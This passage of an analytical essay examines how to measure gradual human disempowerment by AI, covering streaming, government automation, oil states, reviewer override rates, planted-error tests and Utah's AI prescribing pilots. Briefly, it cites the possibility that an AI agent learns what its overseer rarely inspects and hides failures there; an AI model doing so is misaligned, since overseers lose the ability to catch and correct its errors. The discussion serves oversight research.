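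Deezer could test whether listeners' tastes explain AI's small share of listening by including AI tracks in the recommendations of a small, randomly chosen group of users. If AI's share of their listening stayed near 2 per cent, tastes would explain the figure. If it rose to 20 per cent and hardly anyone complained, whoever controls the recommendations would have a large say in what people hear. At present, a company with human managers controls them. If a service let software trained to maximise listening time choose whether to recommend AI tracks, the result might be different without anyone having decided on it.

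Researchers could measure listeners' influence directly by testing what listeners can change. In a survey that Deezer commissioned from the polling firm Ipsos in late 2025, 45 per cent of people who stream music wanted to be able to filter out fully AI-generated songs. Few listeners could do this by ear, since 97 per cent of the 9,000 people surveyed failed to tell AI songs from a human one in a short blind test. Deezer plans to add a switch before the end of 2026 that removes AI tracks, albums and artists from a user's search results. Researchers could check how many AI tracks still get through after a user turns the switch on, and how many users ever find it. Those figures would be a better measure of human influence than the number of uploads.

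Written articles show a similar gap. The marketing firm Graphite estimated in 2025 that AI wrote about half of the new articles in a large sample from the web, but that people wrote 86 per cent of those that appeared in Google's search results. This estimate also depends on detection software, which makes mistakes.

Two more of the paper's cultural indicators have been at least partly measured. The first is how common relationships between people and AI systems are. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, surveyed 1,060 teenagers in 2025 and found that 72 per cent had tried an AI companion and about half used one regularly. The survey measured use, but not whether the teenagers can leave the companion or change its behaviour. The second is how well AI can persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models discuss political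 issues with nearly 77,000 British adults and found that extra training could make a model up to 51 per cent more persuasive. Such an experiment measures how much AI could change people's opinions if somebody used it that way. The change that AI causes in daily life might be much larger or smaller.

The music industry also has a dependence indicator, though so far it is only a forecast. Wendel cites a study by CISAC, an international body for authors' societies, which estimated that nearly a quarter of creators' revenue, as much as €4 billion, is at risk by 2028. If creators lost that revenue while people kept listening to as much music, it would show that the industry can operate with far less paid human work.

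### What governments count

The paper's political indicators are the complexity of legislation, whether democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes, and AI's role in law, policy and security. Governments publish more about the AI systems they own than about what those systems decide.

In the United States, the Government Accountability Office reported in 2025 that AI uses at eleven federal agencies had risen from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282. The count is a crude measure of AI use because it gives a tool that transcribes meetings the same weight as a system that helps decide who gets a benefit.

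A better measure for benefits would count how many decisions were made without a person examining the case, and how many of those the claimant managed to overturn. Data on overturned decisions are often available. When British claimants take a refusal of the main disability benefit to a tribunal hearing, they win about two-thirds of the time. This rate measures human influence and could serve as a baseline, but it comes from a system in which people still make the decisions. If it fell after automation, the software might be making fewer mistakes, or the tribunal might no longer feel able to question the software's refusals of good claims. To find out which, researchers would have to give a sample of the refused claims to independent experts.

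In 2024, UNESCO published a survey of 563 judges, lawyers and other court staff in 96 countries. Of these, 44 per cent had used AI tools for their work, and only 9 per cent said that their organisation had offered guidelines or training. The survey can't show how often AI changed a ruling, because a judge who asked a chatbot to tidy up a paragraph and one who asked it who should win would both count as having used AI.

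AI's role in lawmaking is also hard to measure because nobody has to disclose using it. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance on stolen water meters, and a councillor revealed afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. The council kept its formal authority and could have rejected or repealed the text, so it lost little if any influence. But a researcher counting AI-drafted laws from the public record would have missed this one. The public record is even thinner for police and armed forces. For the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, the relevant number is how many people would have to cooperate before a government could use force against its citizens, since each of those people can refuse. Governments publish how many soldiers they have, but that number could stay the same while machines took over the jobs in which refusing matters.

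The complexity of legislation is easy to measure but hard to interpret. *Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law* (Katz et al., 2020) found that federal legislation in both the United States and Germany grew by about half between 1994 and 2018. AI wrote none of that legislation, so growth by another half by 2042 would only continue the old trend. AI might even make a long law easier for citizens to understand, by explaining the clauses that apply to them. A test of whether ordinary people can find out what a law requires of them, with and without AI, would be more useful than a word count.

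Whether votes still change policy is the only one of these indicators that tracks influence directly. The estimates by Gilens and Page end in 2002. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson and colleagues, 2017) provides a broader baseline for election pledges. It brought together studies of more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries, and found that parties in government were generally much more likely than opposition parties to see their pledges fulfilled. All of those elections took place before generative AI. Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for governments that use it heavily.

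Governments' dependence on taxpayers is better documented. More than four-fifths of American federal revenue still comes from individual income tax and payroll taxes, and across the OECD the equivalent taxes supply roughly half of all tax revenue. These figures overstate how much governments depend on work, because part of the income tax is paid on investment income. Even so, they are much higher than they would be in a state that could ignore its workers.

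### What happened in countries that live on oil

For decades, some governments have been able to rely on oil revenue instead of their citizens' taxes. Kulveit and colleagues and *Token Taxes* both point to these rentier states. The argument is that citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics, and that rulers can use the oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal. If this is right, it is the best available evidence that a government's lower dependence on its citizens reduces their influence.

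In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Michael Ross (2001) tested whether oil exports make countries less democratic, using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He compared each country's oil exports, as a share of GDP, with its score on a democracy scale from 0 to 10, and allowed for income, religion and how democratic the country had been five years earlier. Oil exporters scored lower, including outside the Middle East. A country as reliant on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995 lost about 1.5 points. Ross found some support for the idea that low taxes and generous spending explained part of this, and also that oil states spent more on repression.

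Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that oil states differ from other states in many ways besides oil. A country with oil that scores 2 for democracy may have scored 2 for centuries before anyone drilled a well, so comparing it with a country without oil that scores 8 doesn't show that oil lowered its score by six points. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed as many as 168 countries over time, some of them from the nineteenth century, and looked for falls in democracy as reliance on oil and minerals grew. They generally found none, and in many of their tests, more resource income went with slightly more democracy.

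This seemed to be strong evidence against the theory, but data covering a long period can hide an effect that is present in only part of it. Until the 1970s, foreign companies controlled most of the oil in poorer countries and kept much of the profit. Then governments nationalised the industry and prices rose steeply. *The Big Oil Change* (Jørgen Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil had hindered transitions to democracy since about that time, though not before. That fits the argument about dependence rather well, because oil doesn't free a ruler from relying on taxpayers until the ruler receives the money.

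In *More Oil, Less Democracy* (2011), Kevin Tsui used the timing and size of oil discoveries, which depend more on geology than a government's oil exports do. He estimated that discovering 100 billion barrels, about as much as Iraq originally had, left a country's level of democracy almost 20 percentage points below its previous trend after thirty years. The estimate was less precise when he measured oil per person. Anar Ahmadov's *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (2014) pooled 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil and democracy were negatively associated on average, though the association varied considerably between regions. In *The Institutions Curse* (2016), Menaldo argued that causation often runs the other way, because rulers of weak states turn to oil when they cannot collect taxes.

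On balance, this evidence favours Ross, at least for the period since the 1970s. But most of it concerns autocracies that lasted longer because of oil. In the rich democracies where AI is spreading fastest, citizens already have the vote, so disempowerment would require them to lose influence they now hold.

*Lessons from Strange Cases* (Goldberg, Wibbels and Mvukiyehe 2008) studied American states over about seven decades and found that those with more oil and other resources had less competitive elections. Incumbents became safer even though nobody lost the right to vote. Norway, on the other hand, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one of the most democratic countries in the world. It is a less clear counterexample than it seems, because Norway puts its oil revenue into a fund, spends only a little of it each year and still taxes its citizens heavily. This policy keeps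 the state dependent on its citizens. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about the importance of that dependence, governments should do the same with revenue from AI.

Some direct evidence about taxpayers comes from Laura Paler's *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013), an experiment with about 1,900 people in an Indonesian district. The experiment led some participants to think of the district's budget as their own taxes and others to think of it as a windfall. The tax group did more to monitor the government and was more willing to act against the incumbent. However, the windfall group also became more active when it received information about how the government spent the money. If the same applies to AI revenue, publishing how it is spent might make up for some of the influence that taxpayers lose.

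AI could have a larger effect than oil, because an oil state still needs human soldiers, police and clerks, and AI might replace them as well as the taxpayers. The effect could also be smaller, because a country with strong courts and parties has more ways to resist than most oil states had. A loss of 1.5 points out of 10 is serious, but much less severe than the near-certain collapse in responsiveness that *Token Taxes* predicts from the same example.

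### Which readings count already

The public dashboard *Tracking AI Influence* has places for three key indicators of AI's influence and a news feed. It would be more directly relevant to gradual disempowerment if it paired each measure of AI with a measure of human influence. For example, it could show successful appeals alongside automated benefit decisions, or the number of AI recommendations that people rejected alongside the total.

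Data available at the end of 2026 show a record low in labour's share of income. This is only slight evidence that institutions are coming to depend less on people, because the older trend already made such a low likely. Suppose someone thinks a record low by 2026 had a 90 per cent chance if AI was already reducing the need for workers, and a 70 per cent chance if it wasn't. If they were 50 per cent confident beforehand that AI was having this effect, they should now be about 56 per cent confident. A fall confined to the industries that use the most AI would be much stronger evidence. If its chances were 60 per cent with an AI effect and 15 per cent without one, the same person should move from 50 per cent to 80 per cent.

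The growth in hours worked is evidence against the idea that AI has already replaced much human work overall, but it is weak evidence about 2035 and could hide losses in particular occupations. The tax figures also suggest little replacement so far, since governments still rely heavily on people's earnings. A steady level of voter influence today would therefore not refute Kulveit and colleagues, because they expect the damage to come from a fall in that reliance, which has barely begun.

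In music, Deezer's figures are modest evidence against a loss of human influence. People noticed the large number of AI tracks, Deezer labelled them and stopped recommending them, and listeners will soon be able to remove them. But Deezer is only one company, it has a commercial reason to oppose royalty fraud, and it might change its policy if AI music became popular or cheap enough. The upload figures are not evidence either way.

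The oil studies are some evidence that people would lose influence if their governments stopped needing them, especially where institutions are already weak. The counts of government AI systems are not evidence either way. Repeating the pledge research for governments elected since 2023 would provide relevant evidence, and it needs no new method. If winners' pledges are still fulfilled much more often than losers', researchers would have a baseline from just before governments began to depend less on people, the period for which they most need one.

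## Whether handing over decisions means losing control of them

Several of the indicators that Kulveit and colleagues propose count decisions that have passed from people to AI. Tom Davidson thinks people could gain control even as such a count rises. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that humans are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that AI that reliably served their interests could handle many hard problems better. He says that handing decisions to such AI could increase people's "effective control of the situation", and that refusing could be a grave mistake, which he compares to leaving big decisions to a ten-year-old.

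People already gain control in this way when they hire a good lawyer. Suppose a tenant is facing eviction. If she represents herself, she makes every decision in the case and has a 20 per cent chance of getting the result she wants, whether that is staying or leaving with compensation. If she hires a lawyer, the lawyer takes over about two hundred decisions, such as which documents to file, and leaves her three: what to ask for, whether to accept an offer and whether to keep the lawyer. Her share of the decisions falls from 100 per cent to under 2 per cent, but her chance of getting whichever result she asks for rises to 70 per cent, so the outcome depends more on her choice.

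Programming is a similar case. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that people who use AI to write all their code are not necessarily disempowered, and that many would be glad of the help. One programmer might describe a booking system for a clinic, try it, dislike it and have a different one by evening. Another might accept whatever the AI produces and not know why appointments keep disappearing. AI wrote all the code in both cases, so the share of AI-written code can't distinguish them.

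Davidson's argument applies only to AI that people can trust, and he says he is much more sympathetic to Kulveit and colleagues if AI is not aligned. The tenant can judge her lawyer by getting a second opinion or asking how the lawyer's other cases went. Without such checks, she could not tell whether the lawyer was any good until the verdict. Davidson also says that what matters is whether decisions are good for people, or what they would have wanted. That is a claim about satisfaction rather than influence, so although good decisions might make up for a loss of influence, researchers can still find out whether people have lost any.

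### Signing a decision and being able to change it

Formal authority is usually written into an institution's rules. *Effective control* is the ability to change the outcome in practice, including by noticing and reversing errors. A minister who signs two hundred AI-drafted decisions in a morning has formal authority over all of them, but she controls only the ones she has time to question. A technician who can unplug the server has some control over the decisions even without formal authority.

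People can therefore delegate a decision and keep control if they can find out when something is wrong and correct it in time. If the tenant's lawyer misses a deadline and she learns about it only when the bailiffs arrive, her right to dismiss him is little help. Davidson imagines an owner who stays competitive by letting AI systems make money for him without any oversight. That owner keeps control if he can check and understand the accounts whenever he likes and withdraw his money, but otherwise he has to rely on the systems' own reports of how much he has.

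Davidson adds that people could wait and deal with gradual disempowerment as it emerges, when they would understand it better and could use AI to help. This is a good argument for not panicking, but it holds only if people can still notice problems and act on them after years of delegation, which researchers can test.

### What an override rate leaves out

One possible test is to count how often people override the AI. Suppose a reviewer approves or rejects each of an AI system's decisions. Let $e$ be the share of the decisions that are wrong, $c$ the share of wrong decisions that she catches, and $f$ the share of sound decisions that she rejects by mistake. Her override rate is

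$$o = e\,c + (1-e)\,f.$$

A good AI system with an attentive reviewer can have the same override rate as a poor system with an inattentive reviewer, as these invented figures show.

| | Attentive reviewer | Inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| AI decisions that are wrong | 4.5% | 13.8% |
| Wrong decisions she catches | 90% | 30% |
| Sound decisions she rejects | 1% | 1% |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
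| Wrong decisions that go through, as a share of all decisions | 0.45% | 9.7% |

A change in the override rate can be more informative than its level. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest checking whether reviewers disagree with an AI agent less as time passes or as its work becomes more complex, and whether they approve just as much while spending less time on each review. These signs are ambiguous, because the AI may have improved and reviewers get faster with practice. Comparing a reviewer's override rate in the morning with her rate in the afternoon avoids part of the problem. If she receives cases in random order, the AI is no better in the afternoon, so a fall in overrides probably means that she is tired.

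Planting errors measures her attention directly. An organisation slips some decisions that it knows to be wrong in among the real ones and counts how many she flags. This gives an estimate of $c$. If the organisation also plants decisions that it knows to be sound, it can estimate $f$ and work out the AI's error rate:

$$e=\frac{o-f}{c-f}.$$

An override rate of 5 per cent is then much easier to interpret. But the planted errors have to be about as hard to spot as the real ones. A reviewer who catches every tenfold overdose may still miss a rare drug interaction, and she may pay more attention if she knows some cases are tests. Mitchell and colleagues raise a worse possibility, that an AI agent could learn what its overseer is unlikely to inspect and keep its failures there. The organisation would then learn little about those hidden failures by having a human tester plant errors.

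A commenter on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* accepts that testing with planted errors would reveal many failures of oversight, but notes that it would miss institutional ones. Staff may spot a fault and do nothing because admitting it could expose them to liability, or they may report it and wait months for a response. Suppose a nurse flags 95 per cent of planted dosing errors, but her hospital takes six weeks to act on a flag. She passes the test, yet patients keep getting the wrong dose. The hospital should therefore measure the time from flag to corrected dose, using a practice record so that no patient is at risk. It should also check who bears the consequences of a delay. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody who benefits from an approval should give it.

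Monitoring reviewers has its own drawbacks. It is a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and reviewers can manipulate the measurements. If managers reward a high override rate, reviewers can reach it by rejecting sound decisions.

### Whether people can predict it, and whether they feel in charge

Another test is how well people can predict a system's behaviour. In an example from *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an artist is empowered if she can realise a particular vision, whereas making pictures by prompting current AI is more like curation. A researcher could ask her to describe the picture she expects before the AI generates it, then compare her description with the result.

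People can predict things they cannot change. They might know that an automated treasury will cut pensions every April and still be unable to stop it. People can also control an agent without predicting everything it does. A client who could predict her lawyer's every move would hardly need him, but she does need to predict that he will pursue the result she asked for, tell her about offers and stop when she tells him to. Researchers should test general predictions like these and include unusual cases, because someone who is right about 99 ordinary requests may be wrong about an unusual one that matters more.

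Asking people whether they feel in control is easier than measuring their influence. It can also reveal frustrations that don't appear in logs, such as when users have given up looking for a setting. But people can be wrong about how much control they have, and the best available data suggest that some are.

### What chatbot users hand over

*Who's in Charge?*, the study of conversations with Claude, counts people as disempowered if they end up with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that don't fit their values. Handing something over doesn't count in itself. Somebody who asks a chatbot to write their comment on a plan to clear a forest is disempowered if the comment misstates their view, even though they could have written it themselves, but not if it matches their view. Deferring to an adviser or losing a skill doesn't count on its own either, so under this definition people who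 use GPS are no less empowered because they can no longer steer by the stars.

The conversations date from 12 to 19 December 2025, and the researchers used AI models to classify them. The most common severe risk was that users would form false beliefs, which the researchers found in 0.076 per cent of conversations. They found signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent, and that users had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. These are probably underestimates, because most people who regret taking a chatbot's advice don't go back and tell it.

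The rates varied much more by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for one of the three harms, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development, which made up around 40 per cent of all use. This supports the point about coding, because people relied on the chatbot most where the measured risk was low. However, the study's method may make software development look safer than it is. The study first filtered out purely technical conversations as irrelevant, and its definition doesn't count a programmer's gradual loss of the ability to find bugs unless the loss distorts their beliefs, judgements or actions.

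The trend over time is harder to interpret. In a separate set of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The share also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a change in what people talked about can't explain the whole increase. But as chatbots make fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people may submit ratings to report them, which would make troubling conversations a larger share of those rated. Users may also have become more willing to confide in chatbots.

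Users gave fewer thumbs-up than average to conversations in which they had acted against their values, often because they already regretted doing so. They gave more than average to conversations in which they had adopted false beliefs. So people can often report a loss of control that has gone badly for them, but someone a chatbot has convinced of a conspiracy is likely to report that the chatbot was very helpful.

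Training may not remove the problem by default. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, then had a *preference model*, which scores replies during training, choose among up to 32 answers to each. Anthropic had trained this model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but its choices made disempowering replies neither much more nor much less common. Davidson's trustworthy adviser is possible, but developers would probably have to aim for it.

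### The people who check the machine

Unlike most chatbot users, professional reviewers are trying to catch errors, but experiments suggest that they often fail. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong, so this was in effect a planted-error test. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent, which means that even they missed more than half of the errors. The radiologists might have been more careful with real patients, because nobody's health depended on their answers in the experiment.

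Human reviewers can also make a good AI's results worse. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. When the AI was better than the people, adding the people tended to lower performance. This supports Davidson's view that insisting on a human decision can make results worse. But the experiments measured how many answers were right, not whether anyone could have stopped the AI if it had started to go wrong. A hospital might sensibly accept slightly worse results on ordinary days to keep that ability.

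Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI weakens people's ability to oversee it, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine takes over more of the work, its operators get less practice, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. AI agents carry out many steps on their own, so the reviewer also has to follow a long stream of plans and actions while approving one request after another. The paper describes experienced developers who treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

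The process could also reinforce itself, because developers often train AI on human approval. If tired reviewers approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, and the developer counts each approval as a success, training will produce more summaries of that kind, and reviewers will have even less reason to look closely. This can happen without anyone intending it. Mitchell and colleagues present it as a risk but don't measure how often it happens.

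Some of the best evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help spot growths in the bowel. When the doctors performed colonoscopies without AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4 per cent in the few months afterwards. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the workload may explain some of the fall.

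Doctors losing the ability to spot growths matters more than people losing the ability to steer by the stars, because the resulting mistakes are harder to notice. A doctor who misses a growth may get no sign of it for years, while a driver who cannot navigate without GPS can still see that she has arrived in the wrong town. To keep effective control, people need to be able to recognise a bad result, which may or may not require being able to produce a good one.

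Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they learned to judge the results of search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. They also argue that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. This second argument is weaker, since some of their own remedies could start now. Reviewers can write down their own answer before seeing the AI's, do part of their work without AI and take turns at reviewing. If a hospital did all this and its doctors' unaided detection rate still fell, that would be strong evidence for the pessimists. If the rate held steady, that would mean an institution can delegate heavily and keep the ability to check. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance,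 so hospitals may have to make these practices mandatory.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A Utah pilot that is handing a decision to AI in stages is a useful place to apply these tests. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the state has allowed an AI system from Nolla Health to write initial prescriptions for acne. Patients answer questions and scan their faces with a phone, and the AI chooses a treatment. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the one-year pilot covers mild to moderate acne, and human clinicians handle any medication that isn't applied to the skin.

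ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) sets out the three stages.

| Patients | What physicians do | When they can change the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription | Before the patient receives it |
| Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case, at least weekly | Up to a week or so after the AI issues it |
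| Later patients | A physician reviews a 10 per cent sample each month, and every escalation or side effect | Later still, or never for most cases |

Bruce describes the sample as weekly. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95 per cent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

The share of prescriptions that a physician approves in advance falls from 100 per cent to zero after the first hundred patients. Effective control falls by less, because a physician who finds a poor choice of cream a week later can usually change it with little harm done, and patients can message a physician at any time. The same schedule would be reckless for a drug that can kill in a day.

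Agreement of 95 per cent means an override rate of 5 per cent, so it is just as ambiguous. With the hypothetical reviewers described earlier, a system could pass even if reviewers approved a wrong prescription in almost one case in ten. Physicians who see the AI's recommendation first may also be swayed by it, which they could avoid by writing down their own prescription beforehand.

Whether an AI meets a threshold for agreement with physicians can depend on how the company counts agreement. Since January 2026, Doctronic has run a Utah pilot in which AI renews existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the reviewing physician agreed with 91 per cent of the renewals that the AI recommended. When the first physician wanted more information, a second looked at the case, and in 97 per cent of cases at least one of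 the two approved. Doctronic would have failed a 95 per cent threshold on the first measure and passed it on the second. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has started an independent review. Another company, Legion, has a stricter test. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* says Legion needs more than 98 per cent agreement over its first 250 requests, and then 99 per cent over the next 1,000.

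The kind of disagreement matters as much as the number. Doctronic's AI sent 28 per cent of requests to a physician instead of recommending renewal, and physicians thought 31 per cent of those referrals were too cautious. The company's co-chief executive told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. That may be sensible, but tired reviewers could teach an AI to be careless this way. Utah seems aware of this risk. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state's AI office as saying that it isn't rushing to reduce overcaution. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says that Doctronic grades disagreements by medical risk, and that none of those reported in the first three months was worse than "minor-to-moderate".

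Seeing no serious adverse events in a small group is weak evidence of safety. Even if 3 per cent of patients would suffer one, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none among the first 100. After 500 patients without one, the same reasoning rules out rates above about 0.6 per cent.

One strength of Nolla's first stage is that two physicians review the same cases independently, which makes it possible to estimate how many bad prescriptions they both miss. Suppose one flags four bad prescriptions, the other flags three, and two are on both lists. The second physician found half of the first one's four, so she probably found about half of all the bad prescriptions. Since she flagged three, this suggests a total of six. Together they found five, so they probably missed one. The estimate is very rough with numbers this small, and too low if both physicians overlook the same subtle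 cases, but it requires no planted errors and the company will already have the data.

Planted errors are more necessary in the final stage. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions in a month and ten are seriously wrong. A random sample of 100 has about a 65 per cent chance of including at least one. If the physician catches only 46 per cent of the errors she sees, as the experienced radiologists did, her chance of finding any falls to about 38 per cent. Reviewing every side effect will help, but it won't reveal a cream that does nothing or a melanoma that the AI mistook for a spot.

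Utah is unlikely to learn much of this from the reports it now receives. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, told KSL that companies send in "things like the number of patients that they've served" and the outcomes they have seen. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the new pilots will have outside evaluators. These evaluators would be well placed to plant the errors, and they should repeat the test after each major update. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford warned that companies may be able to change an AI system considerably after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again.

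Controlling a single prescription is different from controlling the programme. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote in a letter that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the state had signed it. Eleven of the fourteen members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The board asked the state to suspend the pilot, but the pilot continued. Other officials, not AI, had taken that decision from the board. The board has since gained some say. The AI office set up a joint working group with it, and Boyd told KSL that board members helped develop the acne pilot. The group's minutes could show whether a board objection has ever changed a pilot's terms.

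Before the last stage begins, Utah could write down what results would count as keeping control. For example, physicians in the sampling stage should catch at least 80 per cent of planted errors, and no fewer than they caught in the first stage. Patients should receive corrected versions of flagged prescriptions within three days. If a company misses its target, the state should hold it back and be able to return every patient to a human clinician within a month. It would be a bad sign if physicians' recorded agreement rose from 95 to 99 per cent while the share of planted errors they caught fell from 90 to 40. It would be worse if they caught and reported the errors but the app went on prescribing the same cream.

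## Whether influence can be measured without value judgements

Two people with opposed politics could agree on how many planted errors a Utah physician caught, but they might still disagree about whether control over acne prescriptions matters as much as control over policing. A measure of human influence over a whole society has to cover both, so researchers face some disputes about values as soon as they choose what to measure. Philosophers and economists have had much the same argument about freedom and power for more than half a century.

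### Definitions without praise or blame

The political theorist Felix Oppenheim wanted definitions of freedom and power that people could apply without agreeing on morals. In *Dimensions of Freedom* (1961), he treated both as relations between people and particular actions. Roughly, an official makes a claimant unfree to appeal if he prevents the appeal or makes it punishable. He has power over her action if he can do either, or can influence her not to appeal. Neither definition depends on whether the appeal deserves to succeed.

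The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) explains that applying this kind of definition requires only knowledge of causes, so people with different moral views can agree on whether someone is unfree. On a rival approach, an obstacle makes someone unfree only if somebody is morally responsible for it. Suppose snow blocks a man's front door and his neighbour could easily clear it but doesn't. Oppenheim would not call the man unfree, but some supporters of the rival approach would. Researchers who measure human influence don't need to settle this dispute, because the man is stuck inside no matter who is to blame.

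Oppenheim's definitions deal with one action at a time, but a claim that a population has lost influence requires some kind of total. Ian Carter, a political philosopher at the University of Pavia, argued in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999) that a total is possible without ranking options by their worth. In *Grounding Equal Freedom* (2021), an interview about his work, Carter says that freedom is valuable as such, and not only for the particular things it lets people do, such as travel or worship. If only those things mattered, a list of them would be enough, and nobody would need to measure a person's overall freedom. On his view, a total that gives more weight to worthier options measures the worth of the options and misses part of what makes freedom valuable.

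Many people who worry about gradual disempowerment seem to think of influence in the same way. They would object to losing control of decisions that nobody cares about yet, because people might care about them later.

Carter counts the combinations of actions that are physically possible. A robber who says "your money or your life" leaves the victim able to keep the money, but not to keep it and then go home. A benefits office can remove combinations in a similar way. Suppose claimants can choose whether to appeal and whether to collect their payments, which gives four combinations. If the office then installs software that suspends the payments of anyone who appeals, claimants can still do either but not both, so three combinations remain. A researcher can record this loss without judging whether the appeals had merit.

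### Traffic lights in Albania

Charles Taylor thought that measuring freedom by counting restricted acts would produce absurd results. In *What's Wrong with Negative Liberty* (Taylor, 1979), he compared Britain with communist Albania, which had banned religion. He supposed, without checking, that Albania's capital had far fewer traffic lights per head than London. Only a minority of people worship in public, and most of them do so once a week, while drivers have to stop at red lights every day. If a researcher counted restricted acts, Albania might therefore come out as the freer country. Taylor concluded that comparing freedom requires judging which purposes matter most to people.

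Doyle (2020), in *A Defense Against Attacks on Negative Liberty*, replies that Taylor miscounted, because religious freedom covers much more than an hour of worship a week. A law that forced everyone to live as the Amish do would restrict their clothes, transport, schooling and work at all hours of the day. And if people had to wait for a green light before every step, they might gladly give up their freedom of religion to get rid of the lights. So the number of restricted acts could explain much of what Taylor attributes to their importance.

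A more basic problem with Taylor's example is that Albania banned private cars. A researcher who counts stops at red lights would find Albania freer, while one who counts the journeys people could make would find Britain freer. The full count probably supports Carter here, but the result depends heavily on what the researcher thinks to count.

Voting is a harder case for Carter than religion. Counting a person's possible actions would make losing the right to vote look like a tiny loss, because voting takes a few minutes of physical action every few years and a single vote hardly ever changes who wins. The difference between how often election winners' and losers' pledges are fulfilled is a better measure because it reflects what voters can change together, but a researcher would choose it only after deciding that elections matter.

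### Three axioms that force a count

Economists have worked out exactly what a person must accept to end up counting options. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, start with three axioms:

1. **Indifference between no-choice situations.** A person with only one option has the same freedom of choice whatever that option is.
2. **Monotonicity.** Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
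3. **Independence.** Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing it from both, doesn't change which set offers more freedom.

They proved that a ranking that satisfies all three, and is consistent from one comparison to the next, must rank sets by the number of options in them. Four hospitals, North, South, East and West, are enough to show why. Write $\sim$ for "offers as much freedom as". The first axiom makes all single hospitals equal, and the third allows a researcher to add a hospital to both sides:

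$$\{N\}\sim\{S\}\;\Rightarrow\;\{N,E\}\sim\{S,E\}$$

$$\{E\}\sim\{W\}\;\Rightarrow\;\{S,E\}\sim\{S,W\}$$

Together these give $\{N,E\}\sim\{S,W\}$, although the two pairs have no hospital in common. The same steps show that all pairs offer equal freedom, then all sets of three, and so on. By the second axiom, North and East together offer more freedom than North alone. Adding West to both sets shows that $\{N,E,W\}$ offers more than $\{N,W\}$. Since sets of the same size are equal, any three hospitals offer more freedom than any two, regardless of their quality.

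Many economists, including Pattanaik and Xu themselves, found this result too crude, so critics tried to identify which axiom was wrong. Amartya Sen rejected the first axiom. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, quote his example of a man who wants to walk home from the office. Sen thinks it absurd to say that the man has as much effective freedom if he may only hop home on one leg as if he may only walk.

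Sen's objection is reasonable if effective freedom includes how good a person's options are. But a measure of influence needs the first axiom. Without it, people could score higher for influence over an automated treasury just because it pays generous pensions, even if no vote can alter it.

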